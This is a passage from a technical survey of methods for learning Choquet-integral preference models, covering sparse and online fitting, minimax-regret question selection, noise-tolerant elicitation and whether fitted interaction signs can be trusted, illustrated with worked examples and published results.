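| Criteria | Error, reweighted | Error, k = 2 | Error, k = 3 | Seconds, reweighted | Seconds, k = 2 |
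|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4% | 10% | 6% | 28 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 4% | 17% | 23% | 123 | 21 |
| 16 | 6% | 22% | 49% | 188 | 345 |

The simulated capacities were sparse and could have masses on large groups, which favours the reweighted method. Overfitting is a likely cause of the 49% for k = 3, because 696 masses were fitted to 500 comparisons without any monotonicity conditions. The limit on group size is not the cause, since every 2-additive capacity is also 3-additive and k = 2 does much better.

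The reweighted method also leaves out the monotonicity conditions, because each one would add an unknown to the dual problem. If monotonicity must hold exactly, Herin returns to the linear programme and adds only the conditions that the current solution violates. With 12 criteria, about 152 of the 24,576 conditions were enough, and the average time fell from 1,213 seconds to 61. With 15 criteria, this approach took almost an hour.

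### Updating after every comparison

A recommender system receives a user's answers one at a time, and refitting the model after each answer is slow. Herin, Perny and Sokolovska, in *Online Learning of Capacity-Based Preference Models*, update the masses directly. For each group S, their algorithm stores an average ḡ(S) of how much the loss would have changed per unit of extra mass. A preference for x over y adds zero to this average if the current model reproduces it by a sufficient margin, and otherwise it adds the lowest score of y on S minus that of x. After t comparisons, the new mass is

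m(S) = −(√t/γ) × sign(ḡ(S)) × max(0, |ḡ(S)| − λ),

where γ is a constant that controls the size of the updates. A group therefore has a mass only if changing its mass would have reduced past losses by more than λ on average.

For a fixed number of criteria, the total time grows in proportion to the number of comparisons. These are averages over 20 simulations:

| Criteria | Comparisons | Accuracy, online | Accuracy, linear programme | Seconds, online | Seconds, linear programme |
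|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 88% | 92% | 0.04 | 1.94 |
| 15 | 750 | 84% | 89% | 0.7 | 246.8 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 79% | no solution | 66.7 | no solution |

This version does not enforce monotonicity. With ten criteria, it violated the monotonicity conditions badly during the first 200 comparisons, although the violations faded with more answers. A second version uses the alternating direction method of multipliers, which handles the fit and the conditions separately. It stores an auxiliary set of numbers that satisfy the conditions, and each update moves the masses towards these numbers, more strongly if violations have persisted. This is faster than computing the nearest capacity after every answer, but monotonicity can still fail at any point. In the tests, the average violation was close to zero from the start, and accuracy was the same. The training time was between those of the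 first version and the linear programme.

### The fewest interactions that fit

A penalty on absolute masses only indirectly limits the number of interactions. An integer programme can minimise the number itself. For a 2-additive capacity, each pair gets a switch b_ij that is 0 or 1, with the condition

−b_ij ≤ m_ij ≤ b_ij,

so a pair can have a mass only if its switch is on. The programme minimises the number of switches that are on while reproducing all the stated preferences.

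The dean's preferences among students A to D require at least one interacting pair, which can again be either mathematics and language as complements or mathematics and statistics as substitutes. Statistics and language cannot be the only interacting pair, because their contribution does not depend on the mathematics mark. The choice between the two possible pairs can change how other students are ranked. Take a student with 16 in mathematics and 8 in the other two subjects, and another with 10 in everything. The function 0.25 × statistics + 0.75 × min(mathematics, language) gives them 8 and 10, while 0.6 × max(mathematics, statistics) + 0.4 × language gives them 12.8 and 10.

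### Predicting only where the simplest models agree

One response is to predict a preference only if all the simplest models imply it. *Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences* (2022) proposed this for options that either have or lack each of several features, building on work by Fishburn and LaValle on pairs of features. *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions* (Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues, 2023) develops the approach further. In its model, each group of features in a chosen family has a positive or negative value, and an option is worth the sum of the values of the groups it contains. Unlike a capacity, this model allows an extra feature to make an option worse.

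In one of their examples, a person ranks all combinations of four elements, which could be flavours of frozen yogurt. Every pair of flavours is better than any single flavour, and every single flavour is better than nothing, but flavours 1, 2 and 3 together are worse than nothing. No model with only single flavours and pairs can represent this, because it would value the triple at the sum of its pairs minus the sum of its single flavours, which here must be positive. Checking every family by computer, Gilbert and colleagues found that the family must contain the four single flavours and the triple, and that these five groups are enough. (The values printed in the paper, 1, 2, 3, 4 and −10, do not quite reproduce the ranking, but 10, 11, 12, 12.5 and −45.5 do.)

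For real data, Gilbert and colleagues define the simplest families in three steps. They first make the largest group as small as possible, then minimise the number of groups, and finally minimise the total number of elements in the groups. The first step is computationally easy, but the second is hard even when every answer is a preference for some combination over nothing. In that case, minimising the number of groups is equivalent to finding the fewest elements that include at least one from each combination, which is the hitting set problem. They solve the second step with switches, as in the programme for pairs.

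To decide whether to predict that A is better than B, a second integer programme searches for a simplest family and values that fit all the answers but make B at least as good as A. If no such combination exists, the method predicts that A is better. Otherwise it tests whether it can predict that B is better, and if that fails too, it makes no prediction. Suppose the only answer is that element 1 is better than element 2. Giving element 1 a positive value explains this, and so does giving element 2 a negative value. Each explanation uses one group of one element, but having both elements is better than having neither under the first and worse under the second, so the method makes no prediction for that comparison.

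Gilbert and colleagues tested the method on the film ratings of 50 users, with eight genres as features:

| Method | Share of pairs predicted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest families | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Linear regression | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Support vector machine | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.65 |

Precision counts any prediction about two equally rated films as wrong, and recall is the share of differently rated pairs that a method orders correctly. Linear regression predicts an order for every pair and has a recall of 90%, so much of the advantage in precision comes from making no prediction about ties. The paper mentions training both on 90% of a user's 45 to 100 films and on 5 to 10 films, so it is also unclear how much data the models had.

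In *A Hybrid Approach to Preference Learning with Interaction Terms*, Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues replace the set of simplest families with the single most probable one. They first use a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar options tend to have similar values, to estimate a probability distribution over the values of the compared options. They then draw values from this distribution and use regression to convert them into values for groups. A family is more probable if the groups outside it usually have values very close to zero, and a prior distribution also favours small groups. Within the most probable family, the method makes only predictions that hold for all values compatible with the answers.

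In simulations with eight features, Gilbert and colleagues compared this family with the one that had generated the data:

| Comparisons | Predicted, most probable family | Correct | Predicted, true family | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–200 | 22% | 96% | 6% | 100% |
| 200–400 | 70% | 98% | 34% | 100% |
| 400–600 | 75% | 99% | 41% | 100% |

The "Correct" figures exclude pairs with the same true rating. The true family allows more possible values, so fewer predictions hold for all of them. With up to 200 comparisons, most of the predictions from the learned family therefore depend on the assumption that some real groups have no value of their own. That assumption was false, but it was still useful for predicting preferences in these simulations, where 96% of the predictions were correct.

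### When a simple model discards real interactions

Simplicity helps most when a few strong interactions affect many different comparisons. If the answers hardly depend on an interaction, a simple model will leave it out whether or not it is real. A penalty can even remove an interaction that is needed to reproduce the answers. Herin's first loss is zero for a tie. A weighted sum with equal weights for statistics and language ties student A with B and student C with D, so it has neither loss nor penalty. The fit therefore discards the interaction behind the dean's two strict preferences.

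Herin's later version avoids this by requiring a minimum margin for each preference, but whether an interaction is worth keeping then depends on how often the person shows the pattern. If the scores are the dean's marks divided by 20, each unit of mass on mathematics and language reduces the total shortfall by 0.1, so the interaction is worth keeping only if λ is below 0.1. Ten pairs of answers with the same marks and preferences would raise this limit to 1. A negative mass of the same size on mathematics and statistics would reduce the shortfall by the same amount, so the penalty doesn't favor either explanation.

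A penalty can also remove many weak interactions that matter together. In a 2-additive capacity on ten criteria, each of the 45 pairs could have a mass of 0.01. A penalty might remove them all, although together they carry 45% of the total weight. For a person with such preferences, limiting the size of groups is a better assumption than limiting their number. Gilbert and colleagues limit size by defining any number of pairs as simpler than a single triple, whereas Herin's penalty is the same for a given mass on a pair or a triple.

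The form of the penalty can favour one kind of interaction over another. The reweighted method penalises the masses of single criteria as well as those of groups, and all the masses must add up to 1. If none is negative, their absolute values also add up to 1, however many groups have non-zero mass. The penalty is therefore the same for all capacities without negative masses, and it increases only when some masses are negative, as they are for substitutes.

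How simple a function appears also depends on the terms used to write it. The highest of eight scores is a single term if the model allows maxima, but with minima alone it needs all 255 masses, each equal to 1 or −1. Herin therefore also tested a model with both kinds of terms on data generated by half the minimum plus half the maximum of eight scores. As λ rose, only these two terms remained. In such a model, the dean's two explanations need two terms each. With minima alone, the one in which mathematics and statistics are substitutes needs four masses, while the other still needs two. A search for the fewest masses would therefore favor complements over substitutes only because the function is written with minima.

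## Making recommendations and choosing questions when answers are few

A penalty or a limit on group size selects one capacity from the many that fit a person's answers. Another approach is to keep all of these capacities and look at what they have in common. For example, every capacity that reproduces the dean's preferences for student B over A and for C over D also ranks a student with 18 in mathematics, 13 in statistics and 9 in language above one with 18, 14 and 8. Mathematics is again each student's best subject and language the worst, so the weights are the same as for A and B. But the dean's preferences do not determine every comparison, such as the one in the previous section between a student with 16 in mathematics and 8 in the other two subjects and a student with 10 in everything.

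### Necessary and possible preference

Angilella, Greco and Matarazzo built a method on this distinction in 2010, which they called non-additive robust ordinal regression. An option x is necessarily preferred to y if x is at least as good as y under every capacity that fits the answers. It is possibly preferred if x is at least as good under at least one of them. (One can test the sign of an interaction in the same way.)

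Each test adds one condition to the linear programme that checks whether the answers are representable, where ε is the smallest margin by which a preferred option wins. To find out whether x is necessarily preferred to y, one adds the opposite condition,

U(y) ≥ U(x) + ε,

and maximises ε. If ε cannot be positive, no compatible capacity ranks y above x, so x is necessarily preferred. To find out whether x is possibly preferred, one adds U(x) ≥ U(y) and checks that ε can still be positive. New answers can only add necessary preferences and remove possible ones.

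After a few answers, there may be no necessary preference within most pairs of options. Someone who needs a complete ranking can use the "most representative" function. Among all functions that fit the answers, it makes the differences in value as large as possible where one option is necessarily preferred to the other, and as small as possible where neither is.

*Using a New Parsimonious AHP Methodology Combined with the Choquet Integral* (Abastante, Corrente and colleagues, 2017) tried this on 21 social housing projects that a foundation in Turin had already financed. The foundation's experts judged the projects on ten criteria. They first made 72 comparisons of reference levels to put the criteria on a common scale. Then they named nine pairs of criteria as complementary, such as the number of beds and the cost per bed, and ranked the social and the technical criteria separately by importance.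 The resulting function put project P11 first and P4 in a four-way tie for seventh.

The experts disagreed with this ranking. They added a single ranking of all ten criteria and an order for six projects, with P1 first, P4 second and P11 sixth, and said that these six were better than the other 15. The new function reproduced that order, as it had to. Four of the five gaps in value between neighbours in that order were exactly 0.005, which suggests that they came from the minimum margin in the programme and do not measure how strongly the experts preferred one project to the next. The first round is more informative, because about eleven statements about criteria, without any comparison of projects, had led to a ranking that the experts rejected.

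### How often each option comes first

Possible preference does not distinguish a result that holds under nearly all compatible capacities from one that holds under very few. Angilella and colleagues therefore draw a large sample of compatible capacities and count how often each option takes each rank. The compatible capacities form a region bounded by linear conditions. Their sampling method, hit-and-run, starts at a point in this region, draws a line through it in a random direction, and moves to a random point on the part of the line inside the region. It then repeats these steps from the new point.

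In one of their examples, 18 options have scores from 0 to 20 on four criteria. The person has said only that criterion 1 is more important than 2, that 3 is more important than 4, and that two pairs of criteria are complementary and one is redundant. Two million sampled 2-additive capacities gave these results for five of the options:

| Option | Scores | Ranked first | Ranked in top three | Rank under the average capacity |
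|---|---|---|---|---|
| a11 | 16, 7, 14, 10 | 26.2% | 59.2% | 1 |
| a17 | 14, 11, 12, 9 | 16.6% | 48.1% | 2 |
| a7 | 14, 20, 5, 10 | 13.8% | 23.3% | 7 |
| a15 | 20, 7, 4, 12 | 12.8% | 21.5% | 10 |
| a1 | 15, 12, 10, 7 | 1.8% | 27.4% | 3 |

Option a11 came first in only about a quarter of the samples, but it beat each of the other 17 options in at least 63% of them. Options with one outstanding score, like a7 and a15, do well if that criterion has a high weight. Option a1, whose scores are more even, hardly ever comes first but is often near the top. Which option to recommend therefore depends on whether the person wants the best chance of getting the favourite or a good result in most cases. The figures can also change quickly. After the person added three comparisons of options, another option came first most often.

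These percentages are shares of a region, not probabilities that the person prefers an option, and they depend on the assumption that all points in the region are equally likely. Sampling cannot prove a necessary preference. Even if x beats y under every sampled capacity, one that was not sampled may rank y higher, and only the linear programme can rule this out.

### The worst possible loss

Minimax regret needs no assumption about which capacities are likely. The regret of recommending x instead of y is the largest value of U(y) − U(x) over all compatible capacities. The worst regret of x is its largest regret against any other option, and the rule recommends the option whose worst regret is smallest. If the regret of x against y is zero or negative, x is necessarily preferred to y.

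Suppose there are two criteria and three options, x = (0.8, 0.2), y = (0.5, 0.5) and w = (0.2, 0.8). Their values are

U(x) = 0.2 + 0.6μ({1}), U(y) = 0.5, and U(w) = 0.2 + 0.6μ({2}).

The two weights can be anything from 0 to 1. If the person prefers x to y, criterion 1 must weigh more than 0.5. If the person also prefers y to w, criterion 2 must weigh less than 0.5. The worst regrets are then as follows, with limiting values rounded to the limit:

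| Answers so far | x | y | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| x over y | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| x over y, y over w | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Before any answers, the rule recommends y, which is never the worst of the three by much. After the first answer, x is certainly better than y but could still score almost 0.3 less than w, if criterion 1 has a weight just over 0.5 and criterion 2 has a weight of 1. The second answer rules this out and reduces the worst regret of x to zero, so questioning can stop, although both weights are still uncertain by 0.5.

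With a weighted sum, the first answer would have been enough, because the two weights add up to 1. The second question is needed because the model allows for interaction. Sampling leads to a similar conclusion. If all pairs of weights are equally likely, x comes first in 75% of the capacities that fit the first answer and w in the other 25%.

### Choosing the next question

The choice of next question matters a great deal. After the person has preferred x to y, comparing y with w reduces the smallest worst regret to zero if the person prefers y, but leaves it at 0.3 if the person prefers w. Comparing x with w reduces it to zero whichever option the person prefers. A common strategy is to compare the current recommendation with its strongest rival, as this question does.

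Regret is hard to compute for a general capacity. Finding the regret of one option against another takes a linear programme with 2^n − 2 unknown weights, and a thousand options form almost a million ordered pairs. *Incremental Elicitation of Choquet Capacities for Multicriteria Choice, Ranking and Sorting Problems* (Benabbou, Perny and Viappiani, 2017) avoids this difficulty by restricting the questions. The person always compares a binary option, which is perfect on one group of criteria and worst on the rest, with an option that scores λ on every criterion. The first is worth the weight of its group and the second is worth λ, so each answer sets a bound on a single weight. Suppose the binary option is perfect on price and comfort, and λ is 0.6. If the person prefers the binary option, then price and comfort together weigh at least 0.6, and so does every larger group that contains them.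 If the person prefers the other option, they weigh at most 0.6 together, and so does each alone.

The regret of x against y depends only on the groups that enter the two Choquet sums, of which there are at most 2n − 1. Benabbou and colleagues prove that one can ignore the other groups, because any weights for the groups in the sums that respect the bounds and satisfy monotonicity among themselves can be extended to a full capacity. Each remaining group gets its lower bound or the largest weight already given to one of its subsets, whichever is higher. With redundant conditions also removed, ten criteria require at most 19 unknowns and 27 monotonicity conditions, compared with 1,022 and 5,120 for the full programme.

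An algorithm can even find the worst case for x without a linear programme. In this case, the groups in y's sum are as heavy as possible and those in x's sum are as light as possible. These requirements conflict only if a group in y's sum lies inside a group in x's sum, since the smaller group cannot weigh more than the larger one. The algorithm first sets the weights in y's sum to their upper bounds. Then, from the largest of x's groups to the smallest, it sets each weight to its lower bound, unless a higher weight would let y gain more than x does. With ten criteria and 1,000 options, finding the smallest worst regret before any answers took 276 seconds with the full linear programme, 58 seconds with the reduced one and 0.014 seconds with this algorithm.

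The program must also choose the group and the score λ. For a given group, a higher λ makes one answer more informative and the other less so. A bisection search finds the λ at which both answers would leave the same regret, and the program asks about the group for which this regret is lowest. To save time, it considers only the groups that appear in the sums for the current recommendation and its strongest rival.

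In the example with three options, after the person has said they prefer x to y, the best question of this kind compares the binary option (0, 1) with the constant option (0.75, 0.75). If the person prefers the constant option, the weight of criterion 2 is at most 0.75 and x can lose at most 0.15 to w. If the person prefers the binary option, w becomes the recommendation and can lose at most 0.15 to x. Either answer halves the regret. A direct comparison of x and w would eliminate it, so the main advantage of the invented options is that they make the calculation fast.

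### How many questions it takes

Benabbou and colleagues tested the method on simulated people who answered without error according to randomly drawn capacities. The losses below are percentages of the smallest worst-case regret achievable before the first question. The guaranteed loss is the largest loss consistent with the answers, and the real loss is calculated with the person's true capacity.

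| Task | Criteria | Questions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing one of 1,000 options | 10 | about 8 | real loss below 10% |
| | | about 20 | guaranteed loss below 10% |
| Sorting 1,000 options into ten categories | 5 | about 5 | average real loss below 10% |
| | | about 30 | largest real loss below 20% |

Twenty questions suffice for a capacity with 1,022 unknown weights because most of these weights do not affect which option is best. With 20 randomly chosen questions of the same type, the guaranteed loss was still above 70%. In a test with five criteria and 150 options, questions comparing the recommended option with its strongest rival worked about as well as questions using invented options, but the calculations took far longer.

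To rank all the options, the program finds the best one, removes it, and repeats the search on the rest, keeping all earlier answers. It asks further questions only if the worst regret is above a chosen tolerance. No option in the final ranking can then be worse than a lower-ranked one by more than this tolerance. With 1,000 options and five criteria, a complete ranking took at most twice as many questions as finding the best option, since the first search had already provided most of the useful information. Raising the tolerance from 5% to 15% of the initial regret halved the number of questions.

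Sorting is computationally easier because it compares each option with fixed thresholds, not with other options. Setting every weight to its upper bound gives an option's highest possible value, and setting every weight to its lower bound gives its lowest. The program puts the option in the category that contains the midpoint of these two values. For example, an option worth between 0.37 and 0.80 has a midpoint of 0.585, so it goes into the category from 0.4 to 0.7. If this is wrong, its true value lies at most 0.1 outside the category. The program then asks the person to name the category of the option with the largest possible error. This reduces the error faster than asking them to compare invented options, but the calculation is practical only with few criteria and a few hundred options.

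Real people may find these questions hard, because an option that is perfect on some criteria and worst on all the others rarely exists. The answers also can never contradict one another or the Choquet integral. The program always chooses λ between the current bounds on a group's weight, so either answer is compatible with everything the person has said before. The dean's preferences about students E to H rule out every capacity if the marks serve as scores, yet the dean could answer all the questions and receive a recommendation without anyone noticing that the model is wrong. Benabbou and colleagues acknowledge that they check neither the person's consistency nor the fit of the model.

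### What one wrong answer does

A method that treats each answer as a strict condition permanently excludes the capacities that conflict with that answer. Suppose the true weights in the example are 0.2 for criterion 1 and 0.4 for criterion 2. Then y is worth 0.5, w 0.44 and x 0.32. If the person mistakenly says that x is better than y and then correctly says that y is better than w, the program recommends x, the least valuable of the three, with a worst regret of zero.

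Herin gives an example in which a single answer determines which option is recommended. The options are evenly spaced on the line from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and the person's utility function is a weighted sum. Comparing any two options shows which criterion has more weight, and therefore which end of the line is best. If the answer is wrong, the program recommends the worst option.

Herin's remedy adapts an algorithm from machine learning by Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni. It starts with a finite sample of capacities, 5,000 in most of the tests, and repeats these steps:

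1. Draw two options at random.
2. Divide the remaining capacities into those that favour the first option and those that favour the second.
3. In each of the two sets, find the capacity that contradicts the fewest past answers.
4. If the two error rates are close, ask the person to compare the options and store the answer.
5. If one error rate is much higher, discard that whole set of capacities without asking.

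For example, if the best capacities on the two sides contradict 45% and 50% of the past answers, the program asks the question. If they contradict 20% and 90%, it discards the capacities on the second side. A single answer therefore never excludes a capacity by itself, and later answers can outweigh a mistaken one. After each round, the program recommends the best option under the capacity with the fewest errors and computes the worst regret over the remaining capacities. It stops when this regret has fallen far enough.

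With 21 options on the line, the results were:

| Chance that an answer is wrong | Method | Questions | Best option recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Strict conditions | 1 | 89% |
| | Noise-tolerant | 3.5 | 99% |
| 30% | Strict conditions | 1 | 74% |
| | Noise-tolerant | 14 | 90% |

The strict method relies on a single answer, so it is right about as often as that answer is. The noise-tolerant method in effect counts each answer as a vote, and it needs more answers when errors are more common.

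A more realistic test used 2-additive Choquet integrals with five criteria and 100 options, none of which was better than another on every criterion. The simulated people based their answers on differences in value between options, with random errors added to those differences. After 30 questions, the option recommended by the noise-tolerant method was on average about 8th in the person's true ranking, compared with 16th for the strict method. The strict method's computed regret fell quickly even as its recommendations got worse, so a low regret is not evidence of a good recommendation when answers may be wrong.

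Herin proves that, with high probability, the noise-tolerant method keeps the capacity in the sample that best predicts the person's answers, and that the regret it computes is at least as large as the real regret under that capacity. But the proof requires a very cautious threshold in step 5. With 5,000 capacities, this threshold prevents the program from discarding any set until it has drawn more than 300 pairs, even if every capacity in the set contradicts every answer. The simulations multiplied the threshold by 0.05 or less, so the proof does not cover the version they tested.

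Drawing pairs at random also uses more questions than focusing on the likely best options, but it produces a model that is useful for other choices. In a test with weighted sums, ten criteria and 1,000 options, Herin compared the method with one by Pourkhajouei and colleagues whose questions cover only options that could plausibly be the best. Both methods needed between 60 and 70 questions, and the options they recommended ranked around 40th to 45th. On new pairs of options, Herin's model predicted 88.5% of the preferences correctly, while the other model predicted 78%. The online algorithms from the previous section are also meant for repeated use, but they do not choose which comparisons they receive.

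### Searching very large sets of options

Some sets of options are too large to list. A delivery company that judges routes by time, cost and emissions cannot compute the regret of every route through 300 cities. RIGA, an algorithm from a later paper by Benabbou and colleagues, searches among capacities instead of routes. It generates a set of possible capacities, uses an existing solver to find a good route for each, and uses minimax regret to choose which of these routes the person compares. The person's answers rule out some capacities. RIGA then combines and slightly changes capacities to produce new ones, and repeats the process.

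The person therefore compares only complete, feasible routes. On problems with 300 cities and seven criteria, RIGA asked at most 25 questions, whereas an older interactive algorithm needed 30 to 60 on problems with 150 cities and six criteria. But the regret covers only the routes the solver has found so far, so it gives no bound on the loss compared with a route the search has missed.

Another algorithm, NEMO-II, also handles contradictory answers. If no function fits them, it drops the oldest comparisons until one does. It can also switch from a weighted sum to a 2-additive Choquet integral. The order of these steps matters for the dean's preferences among students A to D. Switching to the Choquet integral first keeps both preferences, while dropping the older one first makes a weighted sum fit but removes the only evidence of interaction. There are too few answers to distinguish an interaction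 from a mistake. Asking the dean to repeat the comparison, or to compare two other students with the same pattern of marks, would help.

Few interactive search methods both model interaction between criteria and choose their questions carefully. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (Quadt, Čule and colleagues, 2026) reviews about 20 interactive search methods. Only one, a version of NEMO-II, uses the Choquet integral, and it selects its questions at random. The paper's own method chooses informative comparisons and learns a decision tree, which divides the options into regions by thresholds on the criteria and ranks the regions. A tree can represent interactions that depend on absolute levels. For students E to H, it could first separate mathematics marks of 14 from marks of 9, then rank the stronger students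 by language and the weaker ones by statistics. This would reproduce both of the dean's preferences from the raw marks, which no capacity can do. However, a tree gives all options in the same region the same value, and its construction does not prevent a higher mark from counting against a student.

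## What a fitted model shows about how criteria interact

Analysts often use a fitted capacity to explain a person's judgements as well as to predict them, and they read the signs of its interaction indices as facts about that person. *Shapley Regression for Rare Disease Diagnosis Support* (2026), for example, presents a Choquet-based model for diagnosing APDS, a rare immune disorder, directly through its interaction indices "to facilitate clinical interpretation". Interpreting an index's sign this way is safe only if the sign is the same in every capacity that fits the data equally well.

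### Nine capacities for two preferences

Mayag and Bouyssou list nine 2-additive capacities that reproduce the dean's preferences for student B over A and for C over D, with the marks as scores. Here are three of them, with M for mathematics, S for statistics and L for language:

| Function | Interaction M, S | Interaction M, L | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 S + 0.75 min(M, L) | 0 | 0.75 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 7.75 | 7.25 |
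| 0.25 S + 0.1 min(M, S) + 0.65 min(M, L) | 0.1 | 0.65 | 9.1 | 9.7 | 7.75 | 7.25 |
| 0.25 M + 0.25 L + 0.5 max(M, S) | −0.5 | 0 | 13.75 | 14.25 | 9.75 | 9.25 |

Mathematics and statistics are independent in the first function, complementary in the second and substitutable in the third. The indices of the other two pairs are also zero in some of the nine capacities, positive in some and negative in others. A model in which mathematics and statistics complement each other fits the dean's preferences as well as one in which they overlap, which is the usual explanation.

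For a 2-additive capacity, the two preferences imply m(L) + m(ML) + m(SL) > m(S) + m(MS) and m(S) > m(L) + m(SL). Adding these inequalities gives m(ML) > m(MS), so the interaction index for mathematics and language is always higher than the one for mathematics and statistics, whatever their signs.

Even this conclusion depends on the restriction to pairs. An ordered weighted average can give a weight of 0.35 to each of a student's best and worst marks and 0.30 to the middle one. It then values the four students at 11.95, 12.05, 8.75 and 8.65, which reproduces both preferences. But it treats the three subjects alike, and its interaction index is zero for every pair because the interactions cancel, as they do for the median.

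### Necessary and possible interaction

Mayag and Bouyssou call a positive interaction possible if at least one compatible capacity has a positive index for the pair, and necessary if every compatible capacity does. They define negative and zero interaction in the same way, and they consider only necessary interactions safe to interpret.

To test whether a negative interaction is necessary, one adds the condition I_ij ≥ 0 to the linear programme that checks whether the answers are representable. If the smallest margin can no longer be positive, every compatible capacity has a negative index. Adding I_ij ≤ 0 instead tests for a necessary positive interaction. For mathematics and statistics, the smallest margin can reach 0.67 marks with a non-negative index and 1 mark with a non-positive one, so neither sign is necessary. The larger margin is not evidence that the subjects are substitutes,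 since the dean never said how much better B is than A.

One can also minimise and maximise the index itself. Over all 2-additive capacities that fit the dean's two answers, it ranges from −1 to 0.5 for mathematics and statistics, from −0.5 to 1 for mathematics and language, and from −0.5 to 0.5 for statistics and language. (The end points are limits that no compatible capacity reaches.)

If the person states only strict preferences, a zero interaction is never necessary. Kaldjob Kaldjob and colleagues prove this by slightly changing a capacity. Take a compatible capacity in which the index for some pair is zero, and replace its value U(x) with

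(U(x) + ε × lowest score of x)/(1 + ε).

This is still a Choquet integral. Each stated preference holds by a positive margin, so a small enough ε reverses none of them. But all criteria are complements in the minimum, so the index rises from zero to ε/((1 + ε)(n − 1)). In the third function above, the index for mathematics and language is zero. Setting ε = 0.25 raises it to 0.1 and changes the students' values to 12.4, 13.2, 9 and 8.6, which preserves both preferences. For 2-additive capacities, Mayag and Bouyssou add only the lower score of the two criteria concerned, so that no group of more than two criteria gets a mass.

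The same argument works with the highest score, which makes the index negative. So if the index can be zero, it can also be positive or negative. Conversely, if it can be positive or negative, some weighted average of a capacity with a positive index and one with a negative index has an index of zero and still fits the preferences. With strict preferences alone, an interaction is therefore necessarily positive, necessarily negative, or able to be positive, negative or zero. Since a weighted sum has interaction indices of zero, strict preferences that it can reproduce do not determine the sign of any interaction.

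### What binary options can reveal

Comparisons of binary options contain little information about interaction, because the layers built from them can have any increasing weights.

In the earlier example with four criteria and eight layers, the interaction index for criteria 1 and 2 is −0.14 if the weights rise in equal steps of 1/7, and 0.29 if each layer weighs eight times as much as the one below. Both capacities reproduce all the person's answers. With the second set of weights, a group weighs more than all the groups in lower layers together, which makes every interaction positive. Kaldjob Kaldjob and colleagues used this construction in 2020 to prove that strict preferences between binary options never make a negative interaction necessary under a general capacity. Mayag and Bouyssou had proved the same for 2-additive capacities.

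Neither paper settles whether such preferences can make a positive interaction necessary. For pairs of criteria and a general capacity, they cannot. One can give every non-empty group a weight just below 1, with tiny increases from layer to layer. The integral is then close to the maximum, for which any two criteria are substitutes. Strict comparisons of binary options therefore leave the sign of every pair's interaction open. These weights are not 2-additive, so the argument does not apply when k = 2.

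The nonadditivity index of Wu and Beliakov has the same problem. It is the average difference between a group's weight and the summed weights of its parts, taken over every way of splitting the group in two. Kaldjob Kaldjob, Mayag and Bouyssou (2022), in *On the robustness of the sign of nonadditivity index*, study a variant of the dean's example with new marks. One capacity that fits the preferences makes the index positive for all three pairs of subjects and for the three subjects together, and another makes all four values negative.

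Indifferences can be more informative. Suppose someone finds a flat near both a bus stop and a metro station exactly as good as one near the metro alone, but prefers a flat with only a bus stop to one with neither. In a 2-additive capacity, the interaction between bus and metro is

μ(bus, metro) − μ(bus) − μ(metro) = −μ(bus),

which must be negative. Mayag and Bouyssou prove that, when the person compares only binary options with at most two satisfactory criteria, a negative interaction is necessary in exactly this situation: the pair ties with one of its members, and the other member is better than the neutral option. The tie may follow from a chain of answers instead of a direct statement.

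With three or more criteria and a general capacity, the same tie does not rule out a positive interaction, because the bus stop and the metro might complement each other when a third criterion is satisfied. Kaldjob Kaldjob and colleagues show that all interactions can still be positive if no other option ties with the one that is satisfactory on every criterion. They also show that, for up to five criteria, this condition is necessary.

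Comparisons with options that have intermediate scores can show the sign of the interaction even when the person is not indifferent between any options. If a person prefers both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (0.5, 0.5), each criterion must weigh more than 0.5, so the two are necessarily substitutes. If the person prefers (0.5, 0.5) to both, they are necessarily complements.

### Hospitals and human development

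Mayag and Bouyssou apply their test to a ranking of French hospitals for weight-loss surgery. The four criteria were activity (operations per year), notoriety (the share of patients from other parts of France), average length of stay, and technicality (how often the hospital uses up-to-date techniques). The decision maker had given five answers about binary options:

| Hospital satisfactory on | Judgement | Hospital satisfactory on |
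|---|---|---|
| Activity, length of stay | better than | Notoriety, technicality |
| Activity | better than | Notoriety, length of stay |
| Activity | as good as | Activity, length of stay |
| Technicality | better than | Notoriety |
| Activity, technicality | better than | Length of stay, technicality |

The 2-additive capacity fitted to these answers had an interaction of 0.7 between activity and notoriety and −0.1 between activity and length of stay, so the original analysis concluded that the first pair was complementary and the second redundant. Mayag and Bouyssou find that the answers don't support either conclusion. A weighted sum with weights of 0.6 for activity, 0.1 for notoriety, 0 for length of stay and 0.3 for technicality reproduces all five answers, so the answers are not evidence of any interaction.

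In a 2-additive model, the indifference makes the interaction between activity and length of stay equal to minus the weight of length of stay, so these two criteria cannot be complements. Asking whether a hospital that is satisfactory only on length of stay is better than a neutral one would have settled the sign. If it is better, the two criteria must be substitutes, and if the hospitals are equally good, the interaction is zero.

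The United Nations ranks countries by the Human Development Index, which combines scores for life expectancy, education and income. Since 2010 the index has been the geometric mean of the three scores, which is the cube root of their product. This formula replaced a simple average, which had been criticized for ignoring synergies between the three dimensions. Mayag pointed out in *A robust interpretation of criteria interactions* (2024) that the new formula is also additive. The logarithm of the geometric mean is the average of the scores' logarithms, so a weighted sum of the logarithms gives the same ranking.

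Mayag then added a mass of 0.000015 for life expectancy and education together. The ranking of 20 countries (the top and bottom ten for 2021) stayed the same, so a model with interaction also fits it. Mayag concludes that any interaction found in such a ranking is possible but not necessary. This is correct, but an interaction of 0.000015 is too small to matter in practice, and the example does not show that a substantial one would also fit. The range of values the interaction index can take would be more informative than a list of its possible signs.

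### Whether more data would settle the sign

Mayag and Bouyssou themselves mention the main reply to their argument. Timonin proved that the capacity is unique when preferences cover a continuous range of options and the criteria interact enough, and the sign of every index is then unique too. On this view, the dean's example shows only that two answers are too few to determine the signs.

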